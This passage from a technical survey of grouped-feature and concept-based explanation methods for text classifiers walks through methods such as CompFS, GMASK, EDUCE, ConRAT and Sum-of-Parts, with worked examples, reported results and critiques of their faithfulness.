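- Xⱼ is *representation redundant* if I(Xⱼ; X | Z) = 0. Z already contains everything the feature could tell about the input.
- Xⱼ is *relevant redundant* if I(Xⱼ; Y) ≠ 0 but I(Xⱼ; Y | Z) = 0. The feature is informative about the class, but adds nothing to Z.

"Dull" meets the second definition once "flat" is known. In the first invented collection, "not" can never meet that definition because "not" alone has no mutual information with the class.

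The method learns two indicators for each input. One is a matrix G of zeros and ones, with a row for each of k groups and a column for each feature, in which every feature belongs to exactly one group. The other is a list s that marks the m most important groups. Gumbel-softmax supplies both during training. Suppose an input has four features with the values 3, 3, 1 and 7, and G puts the first two in one group and the last two in another:

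1. The method adds up each group, which gives 6 and 8.
2. It copies each sum back to the members of the group, which gives 6, 6, 8, 8. A network tries to reconstruct the original values from these.
3. It sets the groups that s leaves out to zero. If s keeps only the first group, this gives 6, 6, 0, 0, and another network predicts the class from the result.

If the first two features are always equal, the network can recover 3 and 3 from the sum of 6. It can't do the same for the second group, because 8 might be 1 and 7 or 4 and 4. Reconstruction error therefore favours groups of near-copies. The full objective is

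maximise I(X̂; X) + λ · I(X̄; Y)

where X̂ is the result of step 2, X̄ is the result of step 3 and λ balances the two aims. As with L2X, the method maximises a lower bound, which here amounts to minimising the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the cross-entropy of the prediction.

The sums are also a weakness because features can cancel out. If one feature is always the negative of another, each determines the other, but their sum is always zero, so the group loses all the information. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Instance-wise Feature Grouping* (2020) raised this point about genes, whose activity often moves in opposite directions.

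Masoomi and colleagues also give guidance on choosing k, the number of groups. They prove that some grouping preserves all the information about the class if k is at least the number of relevant features, plus one if any features are irrelevant. A feature is relevant if it is informative about the class, either alone or in combination with others. Because relevance is hard to establish in practice, they give a second version that counts features by their correlation with the class, which can only produce a smaller number.

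The result gives a number of groups that is sure to be enough, although they call it a lower bound. Giving each relevant feature its own group and putting everything else in one last group reaches this number without merging any redundant features. Their experiments needed fewer groups. In one set of artificial data, the class depended on four features and six more were pure noise, so the first theorem gives five groups. The method used three and classified at least 99.6 per cent of cases correctly. A NeurIPS reviewer called this theorem "weak" and doubted that it was useful, which seems right, because it doesn't help someone choose k for a text.

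The experiments on artificial data support the grouping itself, since the method recovered the planted groups almost perfectly. In the hardest test, half the inputs had one group structure and half had another. The method classified between 98.7 and 100 per cent of them correctly, compared with between 88 and 99.7 per cent for L2X. Its advantage was less consistent on real data. With all ten handwritten digits it reached 91.6 per cent, against 80.5 for L2X and 90.8 for SHAP, but SHAP was better at telling 3 from 8. On gene data from 1,907 people, it predicted smoking more accurately than the other methods. Another reviewer objected that test accuracy doesn't show whether the groups of genes mean anything.

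Masoomi and colleagues tested the method on artificial numbers, images and gene measurements, but not on text, which appears in the reviews only as a suggestion for later work. The method would need some adaptation for text, because it expects each feature to be a number whose relation to the others can be learned over many inputs. The word at a given position changes from text to text, so the ninth token might be "taste" in one review and "the" in the next.

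### Redundant for the data or redundant for the model

A later paper from the same research group studies text but measures something different. Words can be redundant in the data without being redundant for a particular classifier. A classifier that subtracts one point for "flat" and another for "dull" counts them as separate evidence, however often they occur together. Another classifier might subtract only one point in total, whether a text contains one of the words or both.

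Scores for individual words can fail to distinguish words that interact from words that repeat one another. SHAP adds the words to an empty text in every possible order and averages the change in the model's output that each word causes. Suppose one model outputs 1 only when two words are both present, another outputs 1 when at least one of them is present, and both output 0 otherwise. For a text containing both words, SHAP gives each word a score of 0.5 under either model.

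Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, separate the two cases by counting only the additions made when the other word is already present. Each word still scores 0.5 in the model that needs both words, but zero in the model that needs only one. They call two words *mutually redundant* if they cancel each other's influence in this way.

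Their example is the sentence "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", which a recurrent network classified as negative. "Worst" and "awful" were mutually redundant. "Surprisingly" lost its influence when "worst" was present, but not vice versa, so redundancy can be one-way. The example covers only a single sentence and network, but it shows that one can detect redundancy between words without any reconstruction.

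In the theory of the previous section, the model that needs only one word is the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂. Explaining it exactly takes three groups: "flat" with a contribution of 1, "dull" with 1, and the pair with −1. The pair's contribution is negative because a second complaint adds nothing to the output. A single group containing both words, with a contribution of 1, would be shorter and easier to read, but it would wrongly imply that deleting "flat" alone changes the output.

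### Composite features

Imrie, Norcliffe and colleagues (2022), in *Composite Feature Selection Using Deep Ensembles*, look for features that act jointly. Informally, they want as many groups as possible such that removing any feature from a group makes that group much less predictive. By this definition, "not" and "bad" form a group, but "flat" and "dull" would each be a group of its own, because removing either word from the pair doesn't make it less predictive.

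Formally, a model with N groups must have the form

f(x) = ρ( f₁(x_G₁) + f₂(x_G₂) + … + f_N(x_G_N) )

where x_Gᵢ is the input with only group i kept, and ρ turns the sum into a prediction. Inside a group, features may combine in any way. Between groups there is only one addition. This is close to a self-attributing network, except that no weights depend on the rest of the input, and the parts can be vectors as well as single numbers.

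The method, CompFS, trains a small selector and predictor for every group. Each selector holds a list of probabilities, one per feature, and replaces the features it drops with their average values. The loss combines four things:

- the prediction error of each group by itself
- the prediction error of all the groups combined
- a penalty on group size, equal to the square of the mean selection probability
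- a penalty on overlap, which multiplies the selection probabilities of each feature in every pair of groups and adds up the products

Squaring the size penalty favours several small groups over one large one. With ten features, two groups of two have mean probabilities of 0.2 each, for a penalty of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. One group of four and one empty group have a penalty of 0.16. An ordinary penalty on the number of selected features would be the same for both arrangements. Without the overlap penalty, every selector could pick the same best features.

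Imrie and colleagues tested the method on data whose true groups they knew. Four artificial datasets had 500 features each, and three chemical ones described molecules by 84 possible fragments. CompFS could use up to five groups, although the artificial data never had more than two. To calculate the similarity score in the table, they match each true group with the learned group that overlaps it most, add up the IOUs of these pairs, and divide by the number of true or learned groups, whichever is larger. The last column shows results for an ideal selector that finds all the right features but puts them in one group.

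| Data | True groups | CompFS | One perfect set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate features | {1}, {2} | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Two products | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Two products with a shared feature | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Two products, with correlated features | {1, 4}, {7, 10} | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Chemical data, three sets | known fragments | 0.82, 0.72, 0.62 | 0.50 each |

CompFS, a method designed to find interactions between features, usually recovers groups that share no features. When two groups share a feature, it tends to merge them into a single group, {1, 2, 3}. When features have close correlates, about half of the features it selects are wrong, because a correlate of the right feature predicts nearly as well.

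On handwritten digits, which have no known groups, four groups of 15 pixels were 72 to 81 per cent accurate individually and 95 per cent accurate together, which matched the best single-set methods. On gene data from breast cancer samples, CompFS was slightly worse than a single-set method at predicting a hormone receptor (an area under the curve of 0.830 against 0.843, where 1 is perfect).

CompFS's selection probabilities don't depend on the input, so it uses the same groups for the whole dataset. This suits a table, where column 17 measures the same gene in every patient, but in text the fourth token is "not" in the beer review and could be any word in another. Each vocabulary word could be a feature instead, but then a group {not, bad} would treat "not bad" in the same way as "not fresh, and the smell is bad". "Not" may also belong with "bad" in one sentence and with "flat" in another,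 and CompFS merges groups that share a feature.

### GMASK: word groups for one pair of sentences

*Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2021) introduces GMASK, which explains classifiers that compare two sentences and learns new word groups for every text. In one example, a man plays an electric guitar on stage in the first sentence, and a man plays banjo on the floor in the second. The classifier correctly labels the pair a contradiction. Neither "guitar" nor "banjo" contradicts anything alone, so the explanation needs a word from each sentence.

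GMASK sets the mask by randomly assigning each word i to one of t groups, Zᵢ, and randomly picking one group, G, to be visible. A word's mask value is 1 if Zᵢ = G and 0 otherwise. If "guitar" is in one group and "banjo" in another, the classifier never receives both, so its prediction on the masked text will probably change. This pushes interacting words into the same group. It doesn't push together words that repeat each other, because either one is enough for the prediction.

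Training leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts only the probabilities of the two choices. It minimises

prediction loss − 10 · (H₁ + H₂) + H(G)

The prediction loss is low when the classifier gives the same answer from the visible group as from the full text. H is entropy, which is highest when a probability distribution is even. H₁ and H₂ measure how evenly the words of each sentence are spread over the groups, and training raises them so that every group gets words from both sentences. H(G) measures how evenly the groups share the chance of being visible, and training lowers it so that one or a few groups get most of that chance. Gumbel-softmax makes the two choices differentiable. Sampling between 100 and 1,000 masks per text reduces the noise.

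Before GMASK groups any words, a simpler method called IMASK, which learns a separate mask for each word, picks the ten most important words. If six come from the first sentence and four from the second, GMASK uses four groups, the smaller of the two numbers.

At the end, each word gets a score, which is the sum over groups of its probability of belonging to the group times the group's probability of being visible. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and a word belongs to them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Its score is

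0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74

A word with the opposite memberships scores 0.26.

Chen and colleagues tested these scores on four datasets. In e-SNLI, the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In Quora, QQP and MRPC, it decides whether two texts mean the same thing. They compared GMASK with LIME, L2X, IMASK and IBA, which finds important words by adding noise to the others. The 2021 figures in the table show the average drop in the probability of BERT's predicted class when they removed the top one to ten words from its input. A larger drop is better.

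| Collection | GMASK | IMASK | IBA | L2X | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.282 | 0.310 | 0.221 |
| Quora | 0.309 | 0.232 | 0.199 | 0.119 | 0.153 |
| QQP | 0.181 | 0.139 | 0.144 | 0.134 | 0.110 |
| MRPC | 0.200 | 0.130 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

GMASK's lead is clear on the last three collections and slight on e-SNLI. With an older and smaller attention-based classifier, GMASK was slightly ahead on e-SNLI and Quora, but IBA did better on QQP (0.104 against 0.095) and MRPC (0.109 against 0.091). GMASK scored highest for both classifiers on all four collections in a second test, which compares removing the most important words first with removing the least important first. Given only the four words GMASK scored highest, BERT gave its original answer about 80 per cent of the time, except on MRPC, whose sentences are about twice as long.

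All of these tests use the scores for single words. The step that produces 0.74 discards the groups, so the scores don't show that "guitar" belongs with "banjo", and the limits on single-word scores apply again. The results suggest that learning groups leads to a better ranking of words, but they don't show that the groups are right.

Some of the groups are also doubtful. If the filter keeps five words from each sentence, there are five groups, and a perfectly even spread puts one word from each sentence in every group. This produces five pairs even if the sentences contain only one real pair. If "electric" and "guitar", both from the first sentence, share a group, some other group has no word from that sentence, and the entropy term adds 2.77 to the loss when memberships are nearly certain. Grouping the two words would make up for this only if separating them lowered the probability of the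 classifier's answer from 0.95 to about 0.06. Training can reduce the conflict by dividing some words' membership between groups, but that makes the groups less clear.

GMASK is also a post-hoc method, and the classifier it explains may have combined words in ways that no division into separate groups can represent. GMASK is slow because it fits new masks for each text. On a single graphics card, it took about 43 seconds to explain one BERT prediction, while IMASK took less than a second.

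## Groups that stand for recurring topics or aspects

GMASK forms new groups for every text, so its second group in one text is unrelated to its second group in the next. In other methods, each group stands for the same topic or aspect in every text, but its words change. In beer reviews, for example, group 1 might always hold words about smell and group 2 words about taste. For "The smell is not bad , but the taste is flat .", group 1 would contain "smell is not bad" and group 2 would contain "taste is flat".

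Papers on these methods call the topic or aspect that a group stands for a *concept*. For example, a reader who has learned that group 2 is about taste can interpret that group in any review and see how much taste affects the predictions across thousands of reviews. This works only if the groups within a review differ from one another and each group keeps its meaning from one review to the next.

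### EDUCE: classifying from a list of concepts

Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, reduce each text to a list of yes-or-no answers, one per concept, and predict the class from the list alone:

1. For each concept, a recurrent network reads the whole text and scores every word as a possible start of an excerpt. The system draws a start word and then an end word, so that the excerpt has 3 to 10 words. Two concepts may choose the same excerpt.
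2. The system averages the excerpt's word vectors and computes from the average the probability that the concept is present. A random draw turns this probability into a 1 or a 0.
3. A linear classifier predicts the class by adding up the weights of the concepts that are present.

Suppose there are ten concepts, and in the beer review concept 1 matches "smell is not bad" and concept 2 matches "taste is flat". The classifier's only input is 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0, without any of the words. If "taste is superb" also switches on concept 2, the classifier can't distinguish it from "taste is flat". A concept that helps to predict sentiment therefore has to include the opinion as well as the topic, for example "criticism of the taste".

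The class labels don't require concept 2 to mean the same thing in every review. Bouchacourt and Denoyer therefore add a *concept classifier*, which receives an excerpt and has to identify the concept that selected it. This needs no human marking because the right answer is the concept's own number. The full loss is

prediction loss + λ · (sum of −log p(own number | excerpt) over the concepts present)

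If the concept classifier assigns "taste is flat" to concept 2 with probability 0.9, the excerpt adds 0.11 to the sum. If the probability is only 0.5 because concept 1 often selects similar phrases, the excerpt adds 0.69. Absent concepts add nothing, so this term also favours switching on fewer concepts.

To test consistency, Bouchacourt and Denoyer collected the excerpts that their trained models selected from the test texts. They trained a new classifier on some of these excerpts and measured how often it identified the right concept for the rest. The table gives the 2019 results, in per cent, for ten concepts on DBPedia (encyclopedia entries in 14 classes) and AGNews (news in four classes).

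| Model | DBPedia: class | DBPedia: concept | AGNews: class | AGNews: concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 98.8 | – | 92.1 | – |
| No concept classifier | 97.4 | 25.9 | 88.2 | 31.0 |
| Penalty on the number of concepts present | 96.5 | 44 | 86.3 | 56 |
| EDUCE | 97.0 | 82.4 | 87.5 | 78 |

Training on class labels alone left the concepts thoroughly mixed. The concept classifier separated them and lowered class accuracy by less than one point. However, the test measures almost the same thing as the training loss, and a classifier can tell groups of excerpts apart even if the groups aren't topics.

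Some of the AGNews concepts were topics, such as finance, sport and government. Another concept contained datelines like "london ( reuters". On DBPedia, several concepts differed mainly in grammar. One contained noun phrases like "a secondary school" and "the third book", while another had phrases beginning with a verb, like "is a genus of crane fly".

Consistency doesn't rule out label encoding either. A selector could pick "the taste is" from every negative review to switch on concept 1, and "the smell is" from every positive review to switch on concept 2. Each concept's excerpts would be perfectly consistent and the class predictions accurate.

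On beer reviews, Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained EDUCE to predict all five ratings at once. Its mean squared error was 0.0119, compared with 0.0089 for a model given the full text. In their best run, five of the ten concepts took more than half of their words from sentences about a single aspect. Two of these were mostly about smell, two about palate and one about appearance, but none was mostly about taste. The other five included general praise ("damn good beer") and opening remarks ("12 ounce bottle acquired in a trade").

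### ConRAT: one span per concept

In ConRAT, the method of Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, the predictor reads the excerpts themselves. The designer chooses the number of concepts, K, and one span length, ℓ, for all of them. The model then works in four steps:

1. The selector scores every position in the text for each concept and picks one starting position per concept, using straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The mask for concept k keeps that token and the next ℓ − 1.
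2. Another component summarises each span as a vector and draws a *presence variable* sₖ from it, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't.
3. The predictor reads each span separately and computes class scores Pₖ from it.
4. The output is softmax(Σₖ αₖ · sₖ · Pₖ), where αₖ is a learned weight for concept k.

The weight αₖ is the same for every text, so ConRAT is a self-attributing network that can adapt its weights to a text only by switching concepts off. Suppose ℓ is 3 and the spans from the beer review are "is not bad" and "taste is flat". Suppose also that their scores for "positive" minus their scores for "negative" are +1 and −3, and their weights are 0.5 and 1. The weighted sum is −2.5, which gives a probability of 0.08 that the review is positive. Switching off the first concept lowers the probability to 0.05.

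Two penalties keep the concepts apart. The first is for overlap:

‖M·Mᵀ − ℓ·I‖²

M is a table with one mask per row, I is the identity matrix, and the squared double bars mean the sum of all squared entries. The entry of M·Mᵀ in row i and column j is the number of tokens that spans i and j share. Each diagonal entry is the number of tokens in a single span, and subtracting ℓ makes it zero.

For the spans "but the taste" and "taste is flat", which share one token, M·Mᵀ has 3s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. Subtracting 3 from each diagonal entry leaves two 1s, so the penalty is 2. If the spans shared two tokens, it would be 8, and if they were identical, it would be 18. Because the entries are squared, one large overlap adds more to the penalty than several small ones. The formula also penalizes a span that runs off the end of the text. A span that began at the final full stop would contain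 one token instead of three, which would add (1 − 3)² = 4 to the penalty.

Two spans can share no tokens and still mean the same thing, such as "taste is flat" and "flavour is dull". The diversity penalty addresses this by averaging the cosine similarity between the summary vectors of every pair of spans. The similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

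Both penalties compare concepts only within a single review, not concept 2 in one review with concept 2 in another, so ConRAT has no counterpart to EDUCE's concept classifier. ConRAT instead encourages concept 2 to keep a stable meaning by using the same selector weights to choose its span in every review and by keeping α₂ fixed.

### Distillation, pruning and ablations

Antognini and Faltings add two optional techniques. The first is distillation, in which a teacher network takes the whole review as input, and the loss includes half the squared difference between the teacher's output and ConRAT's.

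The second is pruning, which happens after training. For every pair of concepts, the researchers measure how much the spans overlap on average in the validation reviews, and they keep the concepts with the least overlap. They then set the presence variable to 1 for these concepts and 0 for the others in every review. A pruned model with a smell concept therefore highlights a span for it even in a review that never mentions smell.

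The main experiment used 60,000 beer reviews and only their overall ratings. After training, the researchers matched each concept by hand to the closest of five aspects: appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. They then compared each concept's spans with human sentence labels for that aspect. The table shows the effect of removing one part at a time from a model with five concepts of ten tokens and no pruning. Precision and F1 are averages over the aspects.

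| Version | Class accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConRAT | 89.6 | 47.6 | 26.9 |
| No overlap penalty | 91.1 | 31.5 | 18.4 |
| No diversity penalty | 90.9 | 34.5 | 17.0 |
| All concepts always present | 89.7 | 43.1 | 21.4 |
| No teacher | 86.5 | 45.3 | 27.0 |

Without either penalty, the model predicts the overall rating better but finds the aspects less well. Antognini and Faltings attribute the higher accuracy to spurious correlations. Repetition may also be responsible, because selecting the same strong sentence for two concepts can help prediction. In either case, the model needs more than the overall label to find the aspects. The teacher, by contrast, raises accuracy by three points but barely changes the spans.

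The number of concepts matters in a similar way. With spans of 20 tokens, the researchers trained models with 5, 10 and 20 concepts, then pruned the two larger models to five concepts. Accuracy stayed between 90.2 and 91.4 per cent, but F1 was 41.4 for the model trained with 5 concepts, 44.9 for 10 and 32.8 for 20. Accuracy therefore gives little basis for choosing the models whose concepts resemble aspects.

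A smaller experiment used Amazon electronics reviews that list both pros and cons. With two concepts, ConRAT found the evidence for the review's label but almost none of the evidence against it (an F1 of 6.5). With six concepts pruned to the two most dissimilar, this F1 rose to 23.6. Having two concepts is evidently not enough for one of them to cover the evidence against the label.

The human evaluation tested whether the selected words were plausible, but not whether they were faithful. Crowd workers saw only the words selected from beer reviews and guessed both the aspect and whether the opinion was positive. Random guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. Workers guessed correctly most often with ConRAT's spans, ahead of those from single-rationale models trained separately on each aspect. For every model, they made the most errors on aroma and palate.

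Antognini and Faltings also checked whether each concept's score predicts the rating of its matching aspect, although the model never received the aspect ratings. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Span length | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Taste | Overall (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 91.8 | 91.9 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| 10 tokens | 92.3 | 91.1 | 83.8 | 91.9 | 91.3 |
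| 20 tokens | 67.7 | 74.9 | 77.2 | 80.6 | 91.4 |

The longest spans agree best with the human sentence labels by F1, but their scores predict the aspect ratings worst. This may be because training constrains only the sum of the scores, so one concept's score can offset an error in another's. A reader who takes the score of the "aroma" concept as the reviewer's opinion of the aroma will often be wrong, even when the overall prediction is right.

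### Extractors trained on aspect labels

Supplying a separate rating for each aspect fixes the meaning of a group more directly. *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* (Antognini, Musat and Faltings, 2019) does this with the Multi-Target Masker. For every word, the selector outputs a probability for each aspect and one for "irrelevant", and these sum to 1. To predict the smell rating, for example, the system multiplies every word vector by that word's probability for smell and passes the result through an encoder that all aspects share. A separate classifier for smell then makes the prediction. The words that get a high probability for smell therefore have to be about smell, at least to the extent that smell ratings differ from the other ratings.

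The system highlights each word only for its most likely aspect. In an example from Antognini and colleagues, "The room was large, clean, and close to the beach", the word "room" is relevant to the room, its cleanliness and the location. The probability for "room" might be split equally between the three, but the word is highlighted for one of them at most. The classifiers for the other aspects still receive a scaled-down version of the word.

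They also measured consistency over the whole collection using topic coherence, a score for how strongly an aspect's top words tend to occur together. On beer reviews it averaged 0.295 for the masker, 0.252 for a model with separate attention weights for each aspect, and 0.207 for the method of Lei and colleagues. People looking for words that didn't belong to an aspect found about 1.9 times as many in the other methods' lists as in the masker's.

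Antognini (2022) says in *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* that the masker had the highest F1 on all the target ratings at once. In the 2019 results, however, a variant of the masker scored highest. The variant attaches the mask values to the word vectors and gives the full text to an ordinary classifier, so unselected words can still reach the predictor. The masker itself averaged 78.6 on beer reviews, against 76.5 for a comparable model without masks. On hotel reviews it was slightly behind, at 89.9 against 90.3.

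*MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) puts one special token per aspect in front of the text, and each token collects information only from the words selected for its aspect. A word can belong to several aspects, and an aspect can have no words selected. Each training batch deals with a single aspect, so a review needs only one aspect label. Training this way used 18 per cent less memory and 25 per cent less time than training on all aspects together, and it raised F1 for the palate aspect from 79.2 to 82.0.

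Keeping the aspects apart was essential. When a weaker form of deletion let information pass between the words of different aspects, F1 for palate fell from 82.0 to 3.9, while validation accuracy fell only from 84.7 to 78.4.

However, MARE's masks don't provide the usual guarantee, because deletion begins only at BERT's ninth layer, when every word can already have exchanged information with every other.

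The next table compares precision on beer reviews, which is the percentage of selected words that are in text about the right aspect. The EDUCE figures are for whichever of its ten concepts matches best, and the ConRAT figures are for ten-token spans.

| Method | Ratings used in training | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDUCE | four aspects and overall | 97.1 | 92.4 | 78.2 |
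| Multi-Target Masker | all four aspects | 96.7 | 96.6 | 81.7 |
| MARE | one aspect per batch | 98.7 | 97.5 | 87.4 |
| ConRAT | overall only | 51.7 | 32.6 | 23.0 |

Selection length doesn't explain ConRAT's low precision, because ConRAT selects only about 5 per cent of a review per concept and short selections usually make high precision easier. Missing aspect labels can't fully explain it either, since single-rationale models that had those labels did no better on average in ConRAT's experiments. The methods also use different networks and data samples. MARE trained on the less correlated reviews that Lei and colleagues had selected, while the masker used the original collection.

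The labels also change what the method explains. The masker and MARE can't show how much smell or taste contributed to an overall rating, as ConRAT is designed to do, because they predict each aspect separately and don't combine the predictions.

### Where the shared meaning comes from

ConRAT's concepts resemble aspects to some degree. Several parts of the set-up besides the overall label encourage this resemblance, although Antognini and Faltings present the concepts as discovered from that label alone.

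The span length is fixed. In early experiments, the researchers let the masks vary in length and used only a penalty to keep the words together. The results were much worse, and the researchers suspect that a single label is too weak a signal for the model to learn to satisfy so many constraints.

Ten spans of 20 tokens can fill a 200-token review, and the average review in this sample had only 184 words. The overlap penalty pushes the spans to cover nearly the whole review, so the model divides the text into blocks more than it selects evidence. Even after pruning, five such spans can cover 54 per cent of an average review.

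Beer reviews also suit such a division. Many of the printed examples cover appearance, smell, taste, mouthfeel and drinkability in that order, often with a heading such as "smell :" or "s :" before each part. Suppose every review had 200 tokens, with 40 on each of the five aspects in the same order. A selector that always chose the 20-token spans starting at positions 11, 51, 91, 131 and 171 would have perfect precision on every aspect without using the meaning of any word. Recurrent networks can track position and easily recognise headings. Removing the headings and shuffling the sentences would show how much ConRAT depends on this structure, but the published experiments did not include this test.

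Part of each concept's meaning comes from the people who name it. Five concepts can be paired with five aspects in 120 ways, and choosing the best pairing makes any set of spans look more like the aspects. Repeating the matching with randomly placed spans would show how large this effect is. The name "aroma" fits its concept only loosely, since with spans of 20 tokens, 31.9 per cent of the concept's words came from sentences about aroma, compared with 57.8 per cent for appearance and 74.9 per cent for overall impression.

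Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* that people often can't understand concepts learned without supervision. They name ConRAT as one method with this problem, but don't include it in their experiments. Unlike ConRAT, their system, ECO-Concept, compares each concept across texts, penalizing differences between the concept's vectors in the texts where it is most active.

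ECO-Concept also trains its concepts to be describable. GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024, receives ten texts with a concept's words highlighted and writes a description of the concept. A smaller model then uses the description to highlight words in new texts. The training loss grows with the difference between these highlights and ECO-Concept's own. If GPT-4o identifies no meaning in a concept, training reduces that concept's activity towards zero.

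Sun and colleagues report accuracy comparable to or better than that of ordinary classifiers on seven datasets. ECO-Concept doesn't need people to label concepts, but it draws on a language model's knowledge of what people find meaningful as well as on the class labels. The design also favours plausibility over a strict account of the prediction. The final classifier receives only each concept's total activity, which the system computes from vectors that already mix information from the whole text. Words outside a concept's highlights can therefore affect its activity, even when the concept has a clear description and consistent highlights.

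## Sum-of-Parts: a prediction composed from learned groups

Sum-of-Parts forms new groups for every text, so its groups don't stand for recurring topics. GMASK does the same, but only to explain a prediction that a classifier has already made. In Sum-of-Parts, the groups produce the prediction. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, presented a first version at a workshop. The version of 2025 has three parts:

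1. The selector reads the whole text and outputs up to 20 masks, each of which keeps 20 per cent of the tokens.
2. The backbone, an already trained classifier that stays unchanged ("frozen"), predicts from each group separately. For text, the backbone is BERT. Its output for a group is a logit, a class score before conversion to a probability.
3. The weighting module gives each group a weight between 0 and 1. Many of the weights are exactly zero.

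The output is the weighted sum

f(x) = c₁·y₁ + c₂·y₂ + … + c_m·y_m

where yᵢ is the logit from group i and cᵢ is its weight. In the beer review, "The smell is not bad , but the taste is flat .", suppose that positive logits mean praise. BERT outputs −2 from "taste", "flat" and +1 from "not", "bad", and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The output is then 0.75 · (−2) + 0.25 · 1 = −1.25, which corresponds to a 0.22 probability that the review is positive.

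The backbone can be almost any trained network, and You and colleagues also use the design to classify photographs and analyse maps of matter in the universe.

### From attention to groups

The selector has its own copy of most of BERT's layers. Training adjusts this copy but not the original. The copy turns each token into a vector that also reflects the rest of the text, and an attention layer then compares every token with every other token. For each token, the attention layer produces a list of shares, one per token in the text, that add up to 1. A group consists of the tokens with the largest 20 per cent of the shares in one list.

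Suppose the list for "flat" gives 0.4 to "flat" itself, 0.3 to "taste" and 0.03 to each of the other ten tokens. Twenty per cent of 12 tokens is 2.4, so the group has two members, "taste" and "flat".

A text with 300 tokens has 300 such lists. You et al. use at most 20 of them, from tokens spaced evenly through the text. For a typical MultiRC passage, that is roughly one list per 15 tokens, and each group holds about 60 tokens.

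Before making the cut, they smooth the attention with a Gaussian blur of kernel size 15, which passes some of each token's share to its neighbours, to get unbroken phrases instead of scattered words. If a smaller blur is applied to the beer review, so that each token keeps half of its share and passes a quarter to each neighbour, "flat" has 0.215, the "is" before it has 0.19 and "taste" has 0.165. The group becomes "is flat" and no longer includes the word for what is flat. This matters less in a group of 60 tokens, which usually has room for the whole phrase.

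The text model uses a single attention head (one set of weights for comparing tokens). You et al. observe that groups from the same head are similar and that more heads give more diverse groups. Unlike the losses of CompFS and ConRAT, theirs also does not penalize overlap. A MultiRC prediction may therefore come from several near-copies of one group. Two near-copies with weights of 0.40 and 0.35 have the same effect as one group with a weight of 0.75, so counting the groups with non-zero weight can overstate the number of separate reasons.

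For MultiRC, You and colleagues used the base-size, lower-case version of BERT as the backbone and first trained it on whole passages. They trained the other two parts for 20 passes through the data, although they report that training converged after one. Each prediction takes up to 20 runs of BERT, one per group.

### How sparsemax chooses the weights

When BERT processes a group, it also produces a *hidden state*, a vector from which its last layer computes the logit. The weighting module computes a score for each group from this vector and converts the scores into weights. The usual conversion is softmax, which gives every group at least a little weight. You and colleagues use *sparsemax*, which can give a weight of exactly zero:

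cᵢ = max(sᵢ − t, 0)

Here sᵢ is the score of group i, and t is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose three groups have scores of 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3. If all three had a positive weight, t would have to be (1.2 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 1) / 3 = 0.2. But the third score is below 0.2, so that group gets a weight of 0. Using only the other two scores, t is (1.2 + 0.7 − 1) / 2 = 0.45.

| Group | Score | Softmax weight | Sparsemax weight |
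|---|---|---|---|
| "taste", "flat" | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| "not", "bad" | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| "The", "smell" | −0.3 | 0.12 | 0 |

A reader would have to consider all 20 groups with softmax, because each of them affects the output. Sparsemax always gives a weight of zero to a group whose score is at least 1 below the highest score. The number of groups with nonzero weight therefore depends on the scale of the scores, which a constant in the module controls. For example, doubling the three scores puts the first two exactly 1 apart, so only the group "taste", "flat" has any weight.

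You et al. suggest starting the module from the classifier's own weights. They set its *query*, the vector it compares with each hidden state, to the row of BERT's last layer for the class in question. If the hidden state is the vector that layer takes as input, each group's score is initially its logit, apart from a constant and a scale. The module therefore starts by giving the most weight to the groups that most support the class. With logits of −2 and +1 and a scale of 1, it would give all the weight to "not bad" and output +1. Training has to change these scores before the module can produce the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in the example.

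This matters less when each class has its own logit, because the calculation repeats for each class with its own query and weights. The logit for "negative" might come from the group "taste", "flat" and the logit for "positive" from the group "not", "bad", and the model predicts the class with the larger logit. But the evidence against the prediction appears only among the groups for the other class, so a reader needs to see the groups for both classes.

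### Training through a hard cut

A hard cut has no useful derivative, because a small change in attention almost never changes the mask. The 2023 version avoided this by applying sparsemax to the attention as well. Its masks could contain fractions, so ordinary derivatives worked. But fractional masks let the predictor use tokens that seem to be left out, so You and colleagues switched to masks of zeros and ones.

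To train the selector despite the cut, they multiply each group's logit by

λᵢ = (attention inside group i) − (attention outside group i)

The group "taste", "flat" has 0.7 of the attention in its list and leaves 0.3 outside, so λ is 0.4. If "not", "bad" has 0.6 of the attention in its own list, its λ is 0.2. During training, the output for the review is

0.4 · 0.75 · (−2) + 0.2 · 0.25 · 1 = −0.55

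The loss is the cross-entropy of this output with the correct class. Unlike the number of tokens in the top 20 per cent, λ changes smoothly with the attention, so the selector receives a gradient. If the review's label is negative, a lower output reduces the loss. Increasing the first λ lowers the output, so training concentrates that list's attention further on "taste" and "flat". Increasing the second λ raises the output, so training shifts attention from "not" and "bad" towards the rest of the text.

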